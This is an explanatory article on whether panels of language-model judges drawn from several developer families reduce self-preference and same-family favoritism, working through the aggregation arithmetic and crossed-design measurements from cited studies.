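# Testing whether judge panels drawn from several model families remove favoritism toward one family

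## Model judges, panels and favoritism toward a family

A model judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) that grades text written by language models. Researchers use model judges where no computer program can check an answer against a key, such as when grading whether a summary is faithful to its source or whether medical advice leaves out something the patient needs to know. People can grade this work, but there is far too much of it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of answers to doctors' questions, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) call human review of thousands of scenarios across several models untenable because of its cost and the time it takes. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a comparison of ten models on hospital cases, used model judges because having experts score every output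 was infeasible.

Models good enough to grade are often the ones people want graded, so a judge may end up assessing its own answers or those of another model in its family. If it gives those answers more credit than they deserve, the result depends partly on which model judged. A common remedy is to replace the single judge with a panel of judges from different developers. Testing whether this works requires some care in defining what judges do and what counts as favoritism.

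### Three formats for a verdict

A candidate is a model whose answers a judge assesses. In the first format, pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and answers from two candidates, and picks the better one or calls a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which asks the judge to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation. Some evaluations extend this format to a full ranking. Ansari and colleagues asked each judge to rank eight answers to the same question from best to worst without ties, which amounts to 28 pairwise verdicts. These comparisons are only relative, so the better of two bad answers still wins. The verdict can also depend on which answer comes first, so researchers usually run each pair in both orders.

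In the second format, direct scoring, the judge sees one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) explains that pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, while scoring suits uses that need an absolute level, such as feedback on a student's work. But judges use the scale differently, so one judge's 7 may be another's 9. A judge that gives everyone high marks can also look partial to any single candidate.

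The third format is a checklist, or rubric. The judge gets one answer and a criterion such as "the response contains no commas", and returns true or false. The answer's score is the share of criteria it meets, sometimes weighted by importance. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this format with one criterion at a time and with the whole list at once. Its prompts told the judge to fail any criterion with several parts unless every part was met. A checklist avoids both the order problem and the scale problem, and where a program can verify the criteria, it also provides a ground truth for checking the judge. The judge must still decide whether a borderline answer passes.

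In any of these formats, the judge may also receive a reference answer to grade against, which helps on factual questions it could not reliably answer itself.

### Families, panels and seats

A family is a set of models that one developer releases under the same line, such as Qwen (from Alibaba) or Gemma (from Google). Members of a family usually share training data and methods, and differ mainly in size or version. Pombal and colleagues treat Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B as related, but add that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train on similar data or on the output of one another's models. There is no settled measure of relatedness, so some evaluators group models by company instead. In *DLawBench*, a benchmark of simulated legal consultations, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) don't let a judge score a candidate from the same vendor.

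A panel is a group of judges whose verdicts are combined into one by a fixed rule. Each judge decides without seeing the other verdicts. A judge's place on the panel is called a seat, and a family is seated if at least one of its models is a judge. A panel can therefore include a judge from one candidate's family but none from the family of another candidate in the same ranking.

Three combining rules are common:

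- **Average.** Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), a public leaderboard for how well models stick to a source document, averaged the scores of a Gemini, a GPT and a Claude judge.
- **Majority.** *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of models as sources of information on politics and elections, puts each yes/no criterion to three judges and goes with any two that agree.
- **Median.** Zhang and colleagues take the middle one of three scores.

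Taking the median of a panel's scores is like taking a majority vote on yes/no verdicts. With an odd number of judges, and with yes written as 1 and no as 0, the two rules give the same result. Scores of 5, 6 and 9 have a median of 6 but an average of about 6.7, so the choice of rule affects how far a single generous judge can pull the result.

### Self-preference and same-family preference

Suppose one developer has two models, Alder Large and Alder Small, and a rival has a model called Birch. All three answer the same question equally well, and each answer deserves 6 out of 10. Alder Large then scores the answers without seeing any names. It gives its own answer 8, Alder Small's 7 and Birch's 6.

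The two extra points the judge gave its own answer are an example of self-preference, which is a judge's support for its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. The one extra point it gave Alder Small is same-family preference, which is the same unwarranted support for other models in the judge's family. Favoritism here means either kind of preference.

The condition about quality is essential, because if the two Alder answers had really been worth 8 and 7, the same scores would have been correct. If Alder Large had given all three answers an 8, it would have been lenient but shown no favoritism. The example stipulates what each answer is worth. In a real test somebody has to estimate it, and that estimate is the main difficulty in measuring favoritism.

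Researchers can design experiments that separate the two preferences. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had no judge assess its own output, which rules out self-preference. Pombal and colleagues compute separate figures for a judge's own answers and for answers from other models in its family. Ansari and colleagues include the judge's own answers in their family-level comparison, so it measures the two preferences together, as they acknowledge.

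Banning models from grading themselves would remove Alder Large's two extra points for its own answer but not Alder Small's extra point. Self-preference can help only a model that is also a judge, while same-family preference can help every model the developer enters, including ones released after the organizers chose the panel.

Either preference can change the order of leaderboard candidates that are close in quality. In the example, one point puts Alder Small ahead of an equally good rival. When buyers rely on such rankings, the bias can harm more than prestige. Ansari and colleagues warn that biased judges could favor unsafe medical models and so influence what clinics deploy.

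Training raises the stakes, because there the verdicts change the models. Developers use judges to choose which answers a model should learn from, and also to compute rewards in reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model toward whatever scores well. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning a checklist into a reward. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 if not:

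$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so it equals the highest possible total. Suppose three criteria have weights 5, 3 and −2, and the last one penalizes a fault. An answer that meets the first, misses the second and has the fault should receive a reward of (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. If the judge overlooks the fault, the reward rises to 0.625. If the judge also wrongly marks the second criterion as met, the reward reaches the maximum of 1, and training would reinforce an answer that fails two of the three criteria.

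Favoritism can reinforce itself when the judge and the model in training are the same model or relatives. Pombal and colleagues warn that in self-improvement pipelines, a model that learns from its own verdicts may get better at satisfying its own preferences and not necessarily at the task. The final evaluation may miss this if the same judge runs it. *Rubricon* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both to score a Qwen model's answers during training and to grade the finished model on held-out questions, although the grading used criteria written by experts. The judge and candidate came from different families, so the overlap is no evidence of favoritism, but any bias in the judge would affect both the training and the measurement of its success.

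### The reasoning behind mixed panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel drawn from different families. The idea borrows from human annotation, where pooling several people's judgments evens out their mistakes and tastes. If each judge favors its own family, the Alder judge on a panel of three supplies only one verdict in three, which dilutes its bias. The other two judges favor Birch and a third family, so when the panel ranks all three families, the biases should roughly cancel. Google DeepMind said it used three judges for FACTS Grounding to offset any tendency of a judge to score its own family higher.

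Dilution requires only that the other judges do not share the leaning toward Alder. Cancellation also requires that each rival family have a seat on the panel, with a leaning of about the same size. This added condition often fails in practice. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the updated version of the benchmark, in which the grounding panel consists of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, while the ranking also includes Claude and Grok models. If the two judges favor their own families, no judge on the panel offsets this for Claude or Grok. Other parts of the suite use a single Gemini judge. For the part on factual recall, Cheng and colleagues chose this for simplicity and ease of upkeep, after checking it against a mixed panel.

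### More accurate or less partial

Arguments for panels tend to conflate two claims. They say that a panel is more accurate, meaning that its verdicts more often match the truth or careful human graders, and that it is less partial, meaning that its errors do not systematically benefit one family. Verga and colleagues make both claims side by side for their juries, and readers can easily mistake evidence of accuracy for evidence of impartiality.

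A panel can be more accurate than a single judge and also more partial. Suppose a single judge gets 20 out of 100 comparisons between Alder and Birch wrong, ten in Alder's favor and ten in Birch's. A panel gets only 8 wrong, but all 8 favor Alder. The single judge's errors cancel out in the overall tally, while the panel's errors give Alder eight wins that belong to Birch. A judge can also be impartial but useless, as it would be if it picked each winner by flipping a coin.

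The best-known argument for voting is that it improves accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) traces the appeal of panels to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the panel grows. This result depends heavily on independence. Models from different companies, trained on different data, should make different mistakes, and a vote removes mistakes that only one judge makes but not those that most of the judges share. If several judges prefer the style of one family's answers, adding more judges like them makes the panel more confident without removing the favoritism.

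A test of impartiality therefore needs a measure separate from accuracy. Pombal and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of verdicts that match the reference. To measure self-preference, they take only the answers that failed and compare how often a judge passes its own with how often it passes those of unrelated models.

### The question and three comparisons

The question to test is how much of a family's unearned advantage remains when one of its models still judges. Answering it takes three comparisons on the same answers, with the same instructions to the judges:

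1. The family's judge alone. This gives the amount of favoritism that the panel has to deal with.
2. A panel that includes that judge. Whatever part of the judge's favoritism still shows in the combined verdict is surviving favoritism.
3. The same panel without that judge. This gives the verdict that the remaining judges would have reached by themselves.

In the invented case, Alder Large alone gives Alder Small's answer a 7, though it deserves a 6. If two other judges each give it a 6, the three-judge panel averages about 6.3, so a third of the extra point remains. Removing Alder Large from the panel brings the average down to 6.

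*Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models work out a research idea by asking questions, includes compact versions of the second and third comparisons. Three of the models that asked questions, from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, also served as judges. For each of them, the study compares the result from all three judges with the result without the same-family judge. Two other candidates, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, had no judge from their own family, so their results always use all three judges.

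Most evaluations in use supply only one of the three. FACTS Grounding reports a panel that includes the favored family's judge. Polistemics draws all its judges from families outside the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues take an intermediate approach, in which a judge is recused only from scoring candidates of its own family. Their panel consists of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three judges score a Qwen candidate, which receives the median, but only the GPT and Claude judges score a Gemini candidate, which receives the mean of their two scores. Because the two candidates have different panels, part of the gap between their scores will come from the Gemini judge's strictness if it is stricter or more lenient than the others.

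## How much one partial judge can move a panel

Before collecting any verdicts, we can use arithmetic to estimate roughly how much favoritism to expect in a panel's results. The estimate starts from the same-family lift, L, which is the support a candidate gets from its own family's judge minus the average support it gets from the other judges. We assume for now that the whole lift is favoritism and that the other judges are impartial.

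### Averaging

Suppose a panel has n judges, and the n − 1 judges from other families give a candidate an average score of m. The family's own judge gives m + L. The panel's average is then

$$\frac{(n-1)m + (m+L)}{n} = m + \frac{L}{n}$$

Without the family's judge the average would be m, so including that judge raises it by L/n, where n is the number of judges and L is the average number of points the judge adds to its own family's answers. One extra point from that judge raises the average by 0.33 points in a three-judge panel, 0.20 in a five-judge panel and 0.11 in a nine-judge panel. Awuni and colleagues measured an average lift of 6.7 percentage points, which would raise the averages of those panels by about 2.2, 1.3 and 0.7 percentage points. Because L is an average, a judge that adds two points to half of its family's answers and none to the rest has the same L as one that adds one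 point to all of them.

How much a lift from one judge changes the gap between two candidates depends on the format. When judges score answers separately, a lift of L points for Alder doesn't change Birch's score, so the gap changes by L/n. In a pairwise comparison, the judges divide a fixed amount of support between the two candidates, so Birch loses whatever Alder gains and the gap changes by 2L/n. For example, if an impartial panel of three would split its support evenly, a 10-point lift from one judge makes the split 53.3 to 46.7, a gap of about 6.7 points.

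### Majority voting

Under majority rule, a partial judge's vote on a panel of three decides the outcome only when the other two judges disagree. Suppose each of those two independently backs the answer the partial judge favors with probability p. They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.50 when p is 0.5 and 0.32 when p is 0.8. On a panel of five, the partial judge's vote is decisive only when the other four split two against two. They can do that in six ways, so the probability is 6p²(1 − p)², which is 0.375 when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 when p is 0.8.

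If the partial judge backs its family's answer with probability p + L instead of p, the family's win rate rises by L times the chance that the other judges split. The table shows what share of L is added to the win rate under each rule.

| Judges | Averaging | Majority, p = 0.5 | Majority, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

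In close contests, then, voting passes on more of the lift than averaging does. With three judges and an even contest, a 10-point lift raises the win rate to 55% under voting but raises mean support only to 53.3%. In lopsided contests, averaging passes on more. The crossover is at p of about 0.79 for three judges and about 0.72 for nine.

When contests are close, adding judges also reduces one judge's influence less under voting than under averaging. In *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, Grimmett (2018) calculates how often one voter is decisive in bodies such as the Council of the European Union. If voters are independent and equally likely to vote either way, this chance falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters. Expanding a panel from three judges to nine cuts each judge's share of an average from 1/3 to 1/9, but the chance of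 deciding an even contest only drops from 0.50 to 0.27. Grimmett also considers the case where p, the probability that each voter votes a given way, varies between votes and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The chance of being decisive then averages exactly 1/n, which equals a judge's share of an average. The choice of rule may therefore matter little overall on a benchmark that mixes easy and close contests. It matters most between closely matched candidates, where the ranking is most fragile.

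Near an even split, voting magnifies every advantage, including deserved ones, so its larger response to one judge's favoritism does not make it the more partial rule. If an answer is slightly better and all three judges become more likely to back it by a small amount d, its mean support (the average share of votes it gets) rises by d, and its win rate (how often the panel picks it) rises by about 1.5d. A lift of L from one partial judge raises mean support by L/3 and the win rate by L/2. On both measures, one judge's lift therefore has a third of the effect of a quality advantage of the same size.

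A study that mixes the two measures can therefore mislead. Verga and colleagues used majority votes for right-or-wrong verdicts and averages for ratings from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no clear majority on the ratings. Any favoritism that remained in one task would not be directly comparable with favoritism that remained in the other.

Under majority voting, removing a judge can also change the win rate even if no judge is partial, and an experimenter could mistake that change for favoritism. If each impartial judge picks the better-supported answer with probability p = 0.8, three judges pick it 89.6% of the time, while two pick it 80% of the time if ties count as half a win. Replacing the judge with an impartial one or comparing mean support avoids this drop of almost 10 points.

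A third quantity is the number of outcomes that change. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate disagreed with a balanced four-judge panel on 18.5% of comparisons. This is far more than we would expect from L/n, but it includes changes in both directions and changes caused by ordinary disagreement among judges.

### The median and extreme scores

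*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a framework for rating harm in medical answers, takes the median of five judges' scores because the median limits how far one extreme score can pull the result. In its example, one judge gives 0.6 and the other four give about 0.1, which roughly doubles the average to 0.2 but leaves the median at about 0.1. Zhang and colleagues give another reason to use the median, which is that when their judges split on a yes/no point, the average matches no judge's verdict.

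A mild lean by one judge can change the median by its full amount. Suppose two judges on a panel of three give 5 and 7, and Alder Large gives 7 where an impartial judge would give 6. The median rises from 6 to 7, while the mean would rise by only a third of a point. If the other two judges had both given 6, the median would not have changed. If all n judges are equally noisy, each has a one in n chance of giving the middle score. Over many answers, a small lift of L points by one judge therefore moves the median by about L/n on average, roughly as much as it moves the mean.

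Balakrishnan (2007), in *Permanents, Order Statistics, Outliers, and Robustness*, gives exact figures for a similar problem, in which one of ten independent, normally distributed scores is shifted upward. In units of a single score's standard deviation, a shift of 0.5 moves the average by 0.050 and the median by 0.048. A shift of 4 moves the average by 0.40 but the median by only 0.137, and larger shifts move the median no further. When no score is shifted, however, the median is less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.138 against 0.100 for the average. The average still has the smaller mean squared error at a shift of 2, but the median has the smaller one by a shift of 3.

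### The RoPoLL result

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, prove that averaging puts no bound on the harm one corrupted judge can do, however large the panel. In their model, judge i normally gives a noisy but unbiased score around the true value y*. With probability α_i, it gives a corrupted score instead, drawn from any distribution at all, with mean μ_i. The expected error of the panel's average is

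$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(\mu_i - y^*)$$

If only one judge is corrupted, the error is α(μ − y*)/n. A corrupted score that is nB/α away from the truth therefore produces an error of size B. A larger panel doesn't help, because the proof allows the corrupted score to be further from the truth as the panel grows. This is the L/n rule with no upper limit on L.

The negative result depends only on that model. Acharya and colleagues make further assumptions, including that judges are independent and that less than half the panel is corrupted, to prove guarantees for their alternative, the geometric median. When judges rate several qualities at once, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores. For a single score, it is the ordinary median.

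A fixed scoring scale limits how far one judge can move an average. On a scale from 1 to 10, no valid score is more than 9 points from the truth, so one judge can move a three-judge average by at most 3 points. Experiments by Acharya and colleagues support this. On a dataset with a 0–4 scale, they replaced 40% of scores with values far off the scale. The typical error was about 4,951 with averaging and 9.2 with the geometric median. When they used zeros or mirror-image scores instead, the two rules stayed within 0.3 of each other in the panel they examined. Averaging was slightly better when the injected errors were unbiased noise.

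A mild, steady preference fits the formula in this model of corruption. If α is close to 1 and μ is L above the true score, the error is L/n. But such a preference does not much resemble the failures that motivate the model, such as garbled output that the software reads as zero, or a judge that rates everything near the maximum. None of the injected corruptions was a preference for one family.

Another theorem in the paper suggests why a robust rule may not remove mild favoritism. No rule for combining scores can guarantee an error below a floor proportional to the judges' ordinary noise, and adding judges does not lower that floor if the corrupted share stays the same. A preference smaller than the usual disagreement between judges is hard to distinguish from that disagreement. The median protects well against a broken judge, but a sensible prediction is that mild favoritism will move the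 panel by about L/n under either rule.

### Candidates without a seat

Now suppose two of the three judges are partial. Alder and Birch each have a judge on the panel that gives them a one-point lift, and the third judge comes from a family outside the ranking. Another candidate, Cedar, has no judge on the panel. If all three candidates deserve a 6, Alder and Birch both average 6.33. Their advantages cancel when the panel compares them with each other, but Cedar averages 6 and finishes behind both.

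The same thing happens under pairwise voting. With 10-point lifts, the three judges back Alder over Birch with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, so Alder wins half the time. They back Alder over Cedar with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so Alder wins 55% of the time. Birch also beats Cedar 55% of the time. An experimenter who tested only Alder against Birch would find no favoritism, even though the panel favors both over Cedar.

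Adding more judges from outside the ranking would shrink Cedar's handicap but not remove it. Putting a Cedar judge on the panel would remove it if that judge had the same lift as the others. That condition is hard to meet, since Awuni and colleagues found lifts ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. When two families on the panel have different lifts, the one with the larger lift keeps an advantage equal to the difference divided by n.

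The practical effect of a partial judge depends on which models enter. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which introduced the first version of that benchmark, tested eight models, all from the three families that supplied its judges. It found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. If that were all favoritism, a new model from a family without a judge on the panel would start about 1.1% behind.

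*FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests whether AI advice respects a user's professed faith, is closer to Cedar's situation. It averages the scores of Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, so half of any lift from either judge would remain in the final score. Gemini 3.6 Flash is also a candidate, as is Claude Sonnet 5, while the GPT, Qwen and Inkling candidates have no judge from their own families. Inkling still shared the top of the table with Sonnet 5, so a candidate could do well without such a judge. But under one of the benchmark's three framings, Gemini came third, within 0.04 of the top pair. A lift of 0.08 from its own judge would add 0.04 to its average. This gives a sense of how small a lift could matter, but the ranking is not evidence that one occurred.

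### Two seats, and judges who vote alike

When a family has two judges on a panel, both of their lifts enter the average. If each lift is L, the average of a panel of n judges moves by 2L/n, which is two thirds of L on a panel of three. Majority voting is worse, because two judges out of three are a majority.

On a panel of five, two related judges who always vote the same way decide the outcome unless the other three are unanimous. They therefore decide 75% of contests at p = 0.5 and 48% at p = 0.8, compared with 37.5% and 15% for a single judge. Two related judges can also shift the panel's median score. *No-Harm-Jury* states that with two unreliable judges out of five, the panel's median equals the median of the three reliable ones, but this is true only if the two err in opposite directions. If the reliable judges give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two related judges both give 0.9, the panel's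 median is 0.3, not 0.2.

Correlation among the *other* judges has a different, often helpful effect. Judges who tend to agree split less often, which gives the partial judge fewer chances to decide the outcome. With three judges, the chance of a split becomes 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the other two votes. At p = 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 halves it from 0.5 to 0.25. *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power* (Kaniovski, 2007) also derives a linear effect of correlation for simple majority votes.

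Larger panels need a fuller model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicts the accuracy of juries with correlated errors by drawing the judges' shared chance of being right from a beta distribution. If p is drawn the same way, with a correlation of one third, the chance that the other eight judges on a nine-judge panel split evenly falls from 0.27 to 0.11 when p averages 0.5. But when p averages 0.8, the chance rises slightly, from 0.046 to 0.061, because varying p makes some of those contests close.

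Under averaging, one judge's favoritism of L shifts the panel's score by L/n, whether or not the judges are independent. Correlation between the judges' errors does affect how much random error averaging removes. Acharya and colleagues express this as an effective panel size, n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is that correlation. At γ = 0.5, three judges count as 1.5 independent ones and nine count as only 1.8. Going from three judges to nine then barely reduces the random error, but it still cuts the effect of one judge's favoritism from L/3 to L/9. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine judges may be worth about two independent votes, but a partial judge on such a panel still has one ninth of the weight in the average, not half.

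All of this assumes that the other judges are correlated but impartial. If they also favor the family, the lift misses part of the favoritism, because it measures only how much more the family's own judge favors it. Suppose Alder Large gives Alder Small one undeserved point and two outside judges each give it half a point. The lift is 0.5, and L/n predicts that Alder Large's seat adds about 0.17 points. The panel's score is actually 0.67 points too high, and it would still be 0.5 points too high without Alder Large.

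## Measuring favoritism while holding the answer fixed

The estimates so far start from L, the same-family lift. A test has to measure L without counting a judge's choice of a better answer as favoritism. The simplest measure, how often a judge picks its own answer, does not separate the two.

### Why a judge's wins for itself mislead

The win rate a judge gives its own answers rises with their quality as well as with the judge's partiality, so it makes strong candidates look biased and hides partiality in weak ones. Suppose Alder Large picks its own answer over Birch's in 80% of comparisons. If its answers are better in 80% of them, an impartial judge could produce the same figure. Now suppose Birch is much stronger, and an impartial judge would pick Alder Large's answer only 20% of the time. If Alder Large picks it 35% of the time, it is partial, even though it picks Birch's answer in most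 comparisons.

Average scores have the same problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, warn that the gap between the scores a judge gives itself and the scores it gives others reflects both self-preference and differences in quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, illustrate this with a simulated judge that scores every answer at 0.8 times its true quality and adds 0.25 if the answer is its own. When both answers have a quality of 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40, so the gap equals the bonus. If the other answer stays at 0.5 but the judge's own has a quality of only 0.2, its own scores 0.41 and the gap shrinks to 0.01. If its own has a quality of 0.8, it scores 0.89 and the gap grows to 0.49, nearly twice the bonus.

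To measure favoritism, an experimenter can use a crossed design, in which every judge assesses every candidate's answers. The average verdicts go in a grid with one row per judge and one column per candidate, and the cells where judge and candidate share a family lie on the diagonal. The estimate of favoritism then depends on which other cells the experimenter compares them with.

### Four open-weight families in a full grid

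Awuni and colleagues built such a grid for Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, four open-weight families whose models anyone can download and run. They used a larger and a smaller model from each family, and no model judged its own output. The 194 prompts came from three public collections of open-ended requests. The four families form six pairs, and all four judges compared each pair's answers to every prompt in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. Averaging the two orders keeps a judge that always picks the first answer from favoring either family.

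The study's pilot included a fifth family, Falcon. Awuni and colleagues left it out of the main results based on criteria they had set before computing any preference scores. As a judge, Falcon called a tie in 88.5% of comparisons, compared with an average of 3.4% for the others.

Let P(j,c) be the average support that judge family j gives candidate family c. Each comparison hands out one unit of support, which goes to the winner or is split evenly in a tie. Every candidate family appears equally often, so each judge's row must average exactly 0.5. Awuni and colleagues break each cell into four parts:

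$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

μ is the overall average, a_j is the general generosity of judge j, and b_c is the general strength of candidate c. γ_jc is the remaining support specific to judge j and candidate c. Same-family preference should appear in γ_jc when j and c belong to the same family. To make the split unique, the b terms sum to zero across candidates, and the γ terms sum to zero along every row and column. Because the contests are pairwise, each judge's row averages 0.5, so μ is 0.5 and every a_j is zero.

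### Along the row or down the column

The natural comparison runs along the row. It takes a judge's support for its own family f and subtracts the judge's average support for the other three:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \left(b_f - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} b_c\right) + \left(\gamma_{ff} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f}\gamma_{fc}\right)$$

Since the b terms sum to zero, the other three add up to −b_f, and the first bracket equals (4/3)b_f. The second bracket equals (4/3)γ_ff for the same reason. The row comparison therefore gives (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), which mixes the preference with the strength of the family's answers.

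The alternative runs down the column. It keeps the candidate family fixed and compares its own judge with the other three:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

Every cell in this comparison contains the same b_f, so candidate strength cancels. This is the same-family lift. The results for Qwen and Yi show how much the choice matters:

| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
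| Support from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| That judge's average support for the other three families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| **Row difference** | **0.160** | **−0.004** |
| Average support for this family from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| **Column difference** | **0.076** | **0.076** |

Qwen's judge looks strongly partial and Yi's looks impartial when measured along the row, but both have the same lift when measured down the column. Qwen had the strongest answers of the four families and Yi the weakest, so candidate strength added about 0.084 to Qwen's row figure and took about 0.080 from Yi's. Across the four families, the row measure correlates at 0.95 with Bradley–Terry ability, a standard rating of strength based on pairwise wins, while the column measure correlates at −0.24. Four families are very few for a correlation, but the algebra would hold for any number.

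Averaged over all four families, the two measures agree at 0.067 because the b terms cancel. A study that uses rows can therefore get the overall level right while misjudging each family. The agreement depends on a complete grid. If only the developers of the strongest models supply judges, their b terms no longer cancel, and the average row difference also overstates favoritism.

All four lifts were positive. Gemma's was the largest at 0.084, followed by Yi and Qwen at 0.076 and Llama at 0.034. The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from 0.053 to 0.084. Llama's interval runs from 0.007 to 0.060, so its lower end is close to zero.

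These lifts compare each judge with others that have their own biases. When the Gemma judge favors Gemma over Qwen, it lowers the outside support for Qwen and so raises Qwen's lift. If each judge favors only its own family, this effect accounts for a quarter of the average lift. On average, a family's own judge gave it support of 0.551, which is about 5 points more than an impartial judge would give, rather than the average lift of 6.7 points.

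### Whether the other judges are right

Holding the answer fixed shows that a family's own judge is more favorable than the others, but not which judge is right. The Qwen judge might notice real merits in Qwen's answers that the other three miss, and the column difference would look the same.

Awuni and colleagues used human labels to test this. Three people with graduate training in language processing labeled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers dropped one labeler under quality rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Using the 248 of these with complete data, the researchers ran a regression to estimate how much sharing a family with the candidate raised a judge's support. The coefficient was 0.370 without the human verdict and 0.382 with it, so the odds of support rose by almost half in both cases. If the family's answers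 were better in ways that people could see, adding the human verdict should have pulled the coefficient toward zero.

The labels are a rough check, though, because the two remaining labelers agreed on only 66.5% of the 400 pairs, and the analysis leaves out the rest, which are probably the closest in quality. The result makes it unlikely that obvious differences in quality explain the lift, but subtle ones could account for some of it. Controlling for answer length, similarity of style and Bradley–Terry ability also did not shrink the family coefficient in the full data.

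The main experiment used compressed models as judges, which store each parameter with less precision to save memory. As a second check, Awuni and colleagues reran the judging at higher precision (16 bits per parameter) with the four smaller judges on 66 of the prompts. The overall lift was 0.066, with an interval from 0.045 to 0.089. All four families again had positive lifts, but the intervals for Qwen and Llama reached zero.

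The near-perfect match with the original 0.067 is partly luck, because the rerun changed the size of the judges as well as their precision. When compressed, the smaller judges had an overall lift of only 0.046. The estimate was positive in all 72 combinations of tie rules, prompt sources and judge sizes, but it ranged from 0.039 to 0.231, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

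### Eight judges rank medical answers

Ansari and colleagues made the same kind of comparison using rankings and current commercial models. They used two models from each of four families: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, and Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B. All eight answered 620 clinical questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to an online service. Each model judged every answer, including its own, without seeing which model wrote it. For each question, the judge scored the eight answers on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and then ranked them from first to last.

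Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is a column comparison for ranks. Let r_kqj be the rank that judge k gives model j's answer to question q, where 1 is best, and let J be the number of judges. The bias of judge j on that question is

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

The first term is the average rank from the other seven judges, and the second is the rank from the model that wrote the answer. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, D is +2.

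Across all questions, judges favored their own answers by an average of 1.22 positions (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), about a sixth of the seven-position maximum. All eight judges showed this favoritism, by amounts ranging from 0.32 to 2.94 positions. When the researchers dropped the five criteria and asked only for a ranking on 100 of the questions, the average was 1.26.

They also report each judge's win rate for its own answers. A judge that ranks its own answers above a share w of the seven others gives them an average rank of 1 + 7(1 − w). The table uses this formula to estimate where each judge ranked its own answers, and adds the Answer Rank Bias to estimate where the other seven judges ranked them.

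| Judge | Own-answer win rate | Rank from itself (approx.) | Rank from others (approx.) | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
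| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The other judges ranked Opus's answers near the top and the Qwen answers near the bottom, so win rate alone makes Opus look like the most partial judge and the two Qwen models look harsh on themselves. Yet both Qwen judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. Sol has a lower win rate than Opus but three times the bias, because the other judges considered its answers mediocre.

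Answer Rank Bias has its own limitation at the top of the ranking, where it can understate favoritism. The other judges already placed Opus's answers at about 2.0, so Opus as judge could raise them by only about one position, and it raised them by nearly that much (+0.97). This figure is therefore no evidence that Opus is less partial than Sol, because Opus might have raised a weaker answer much further.

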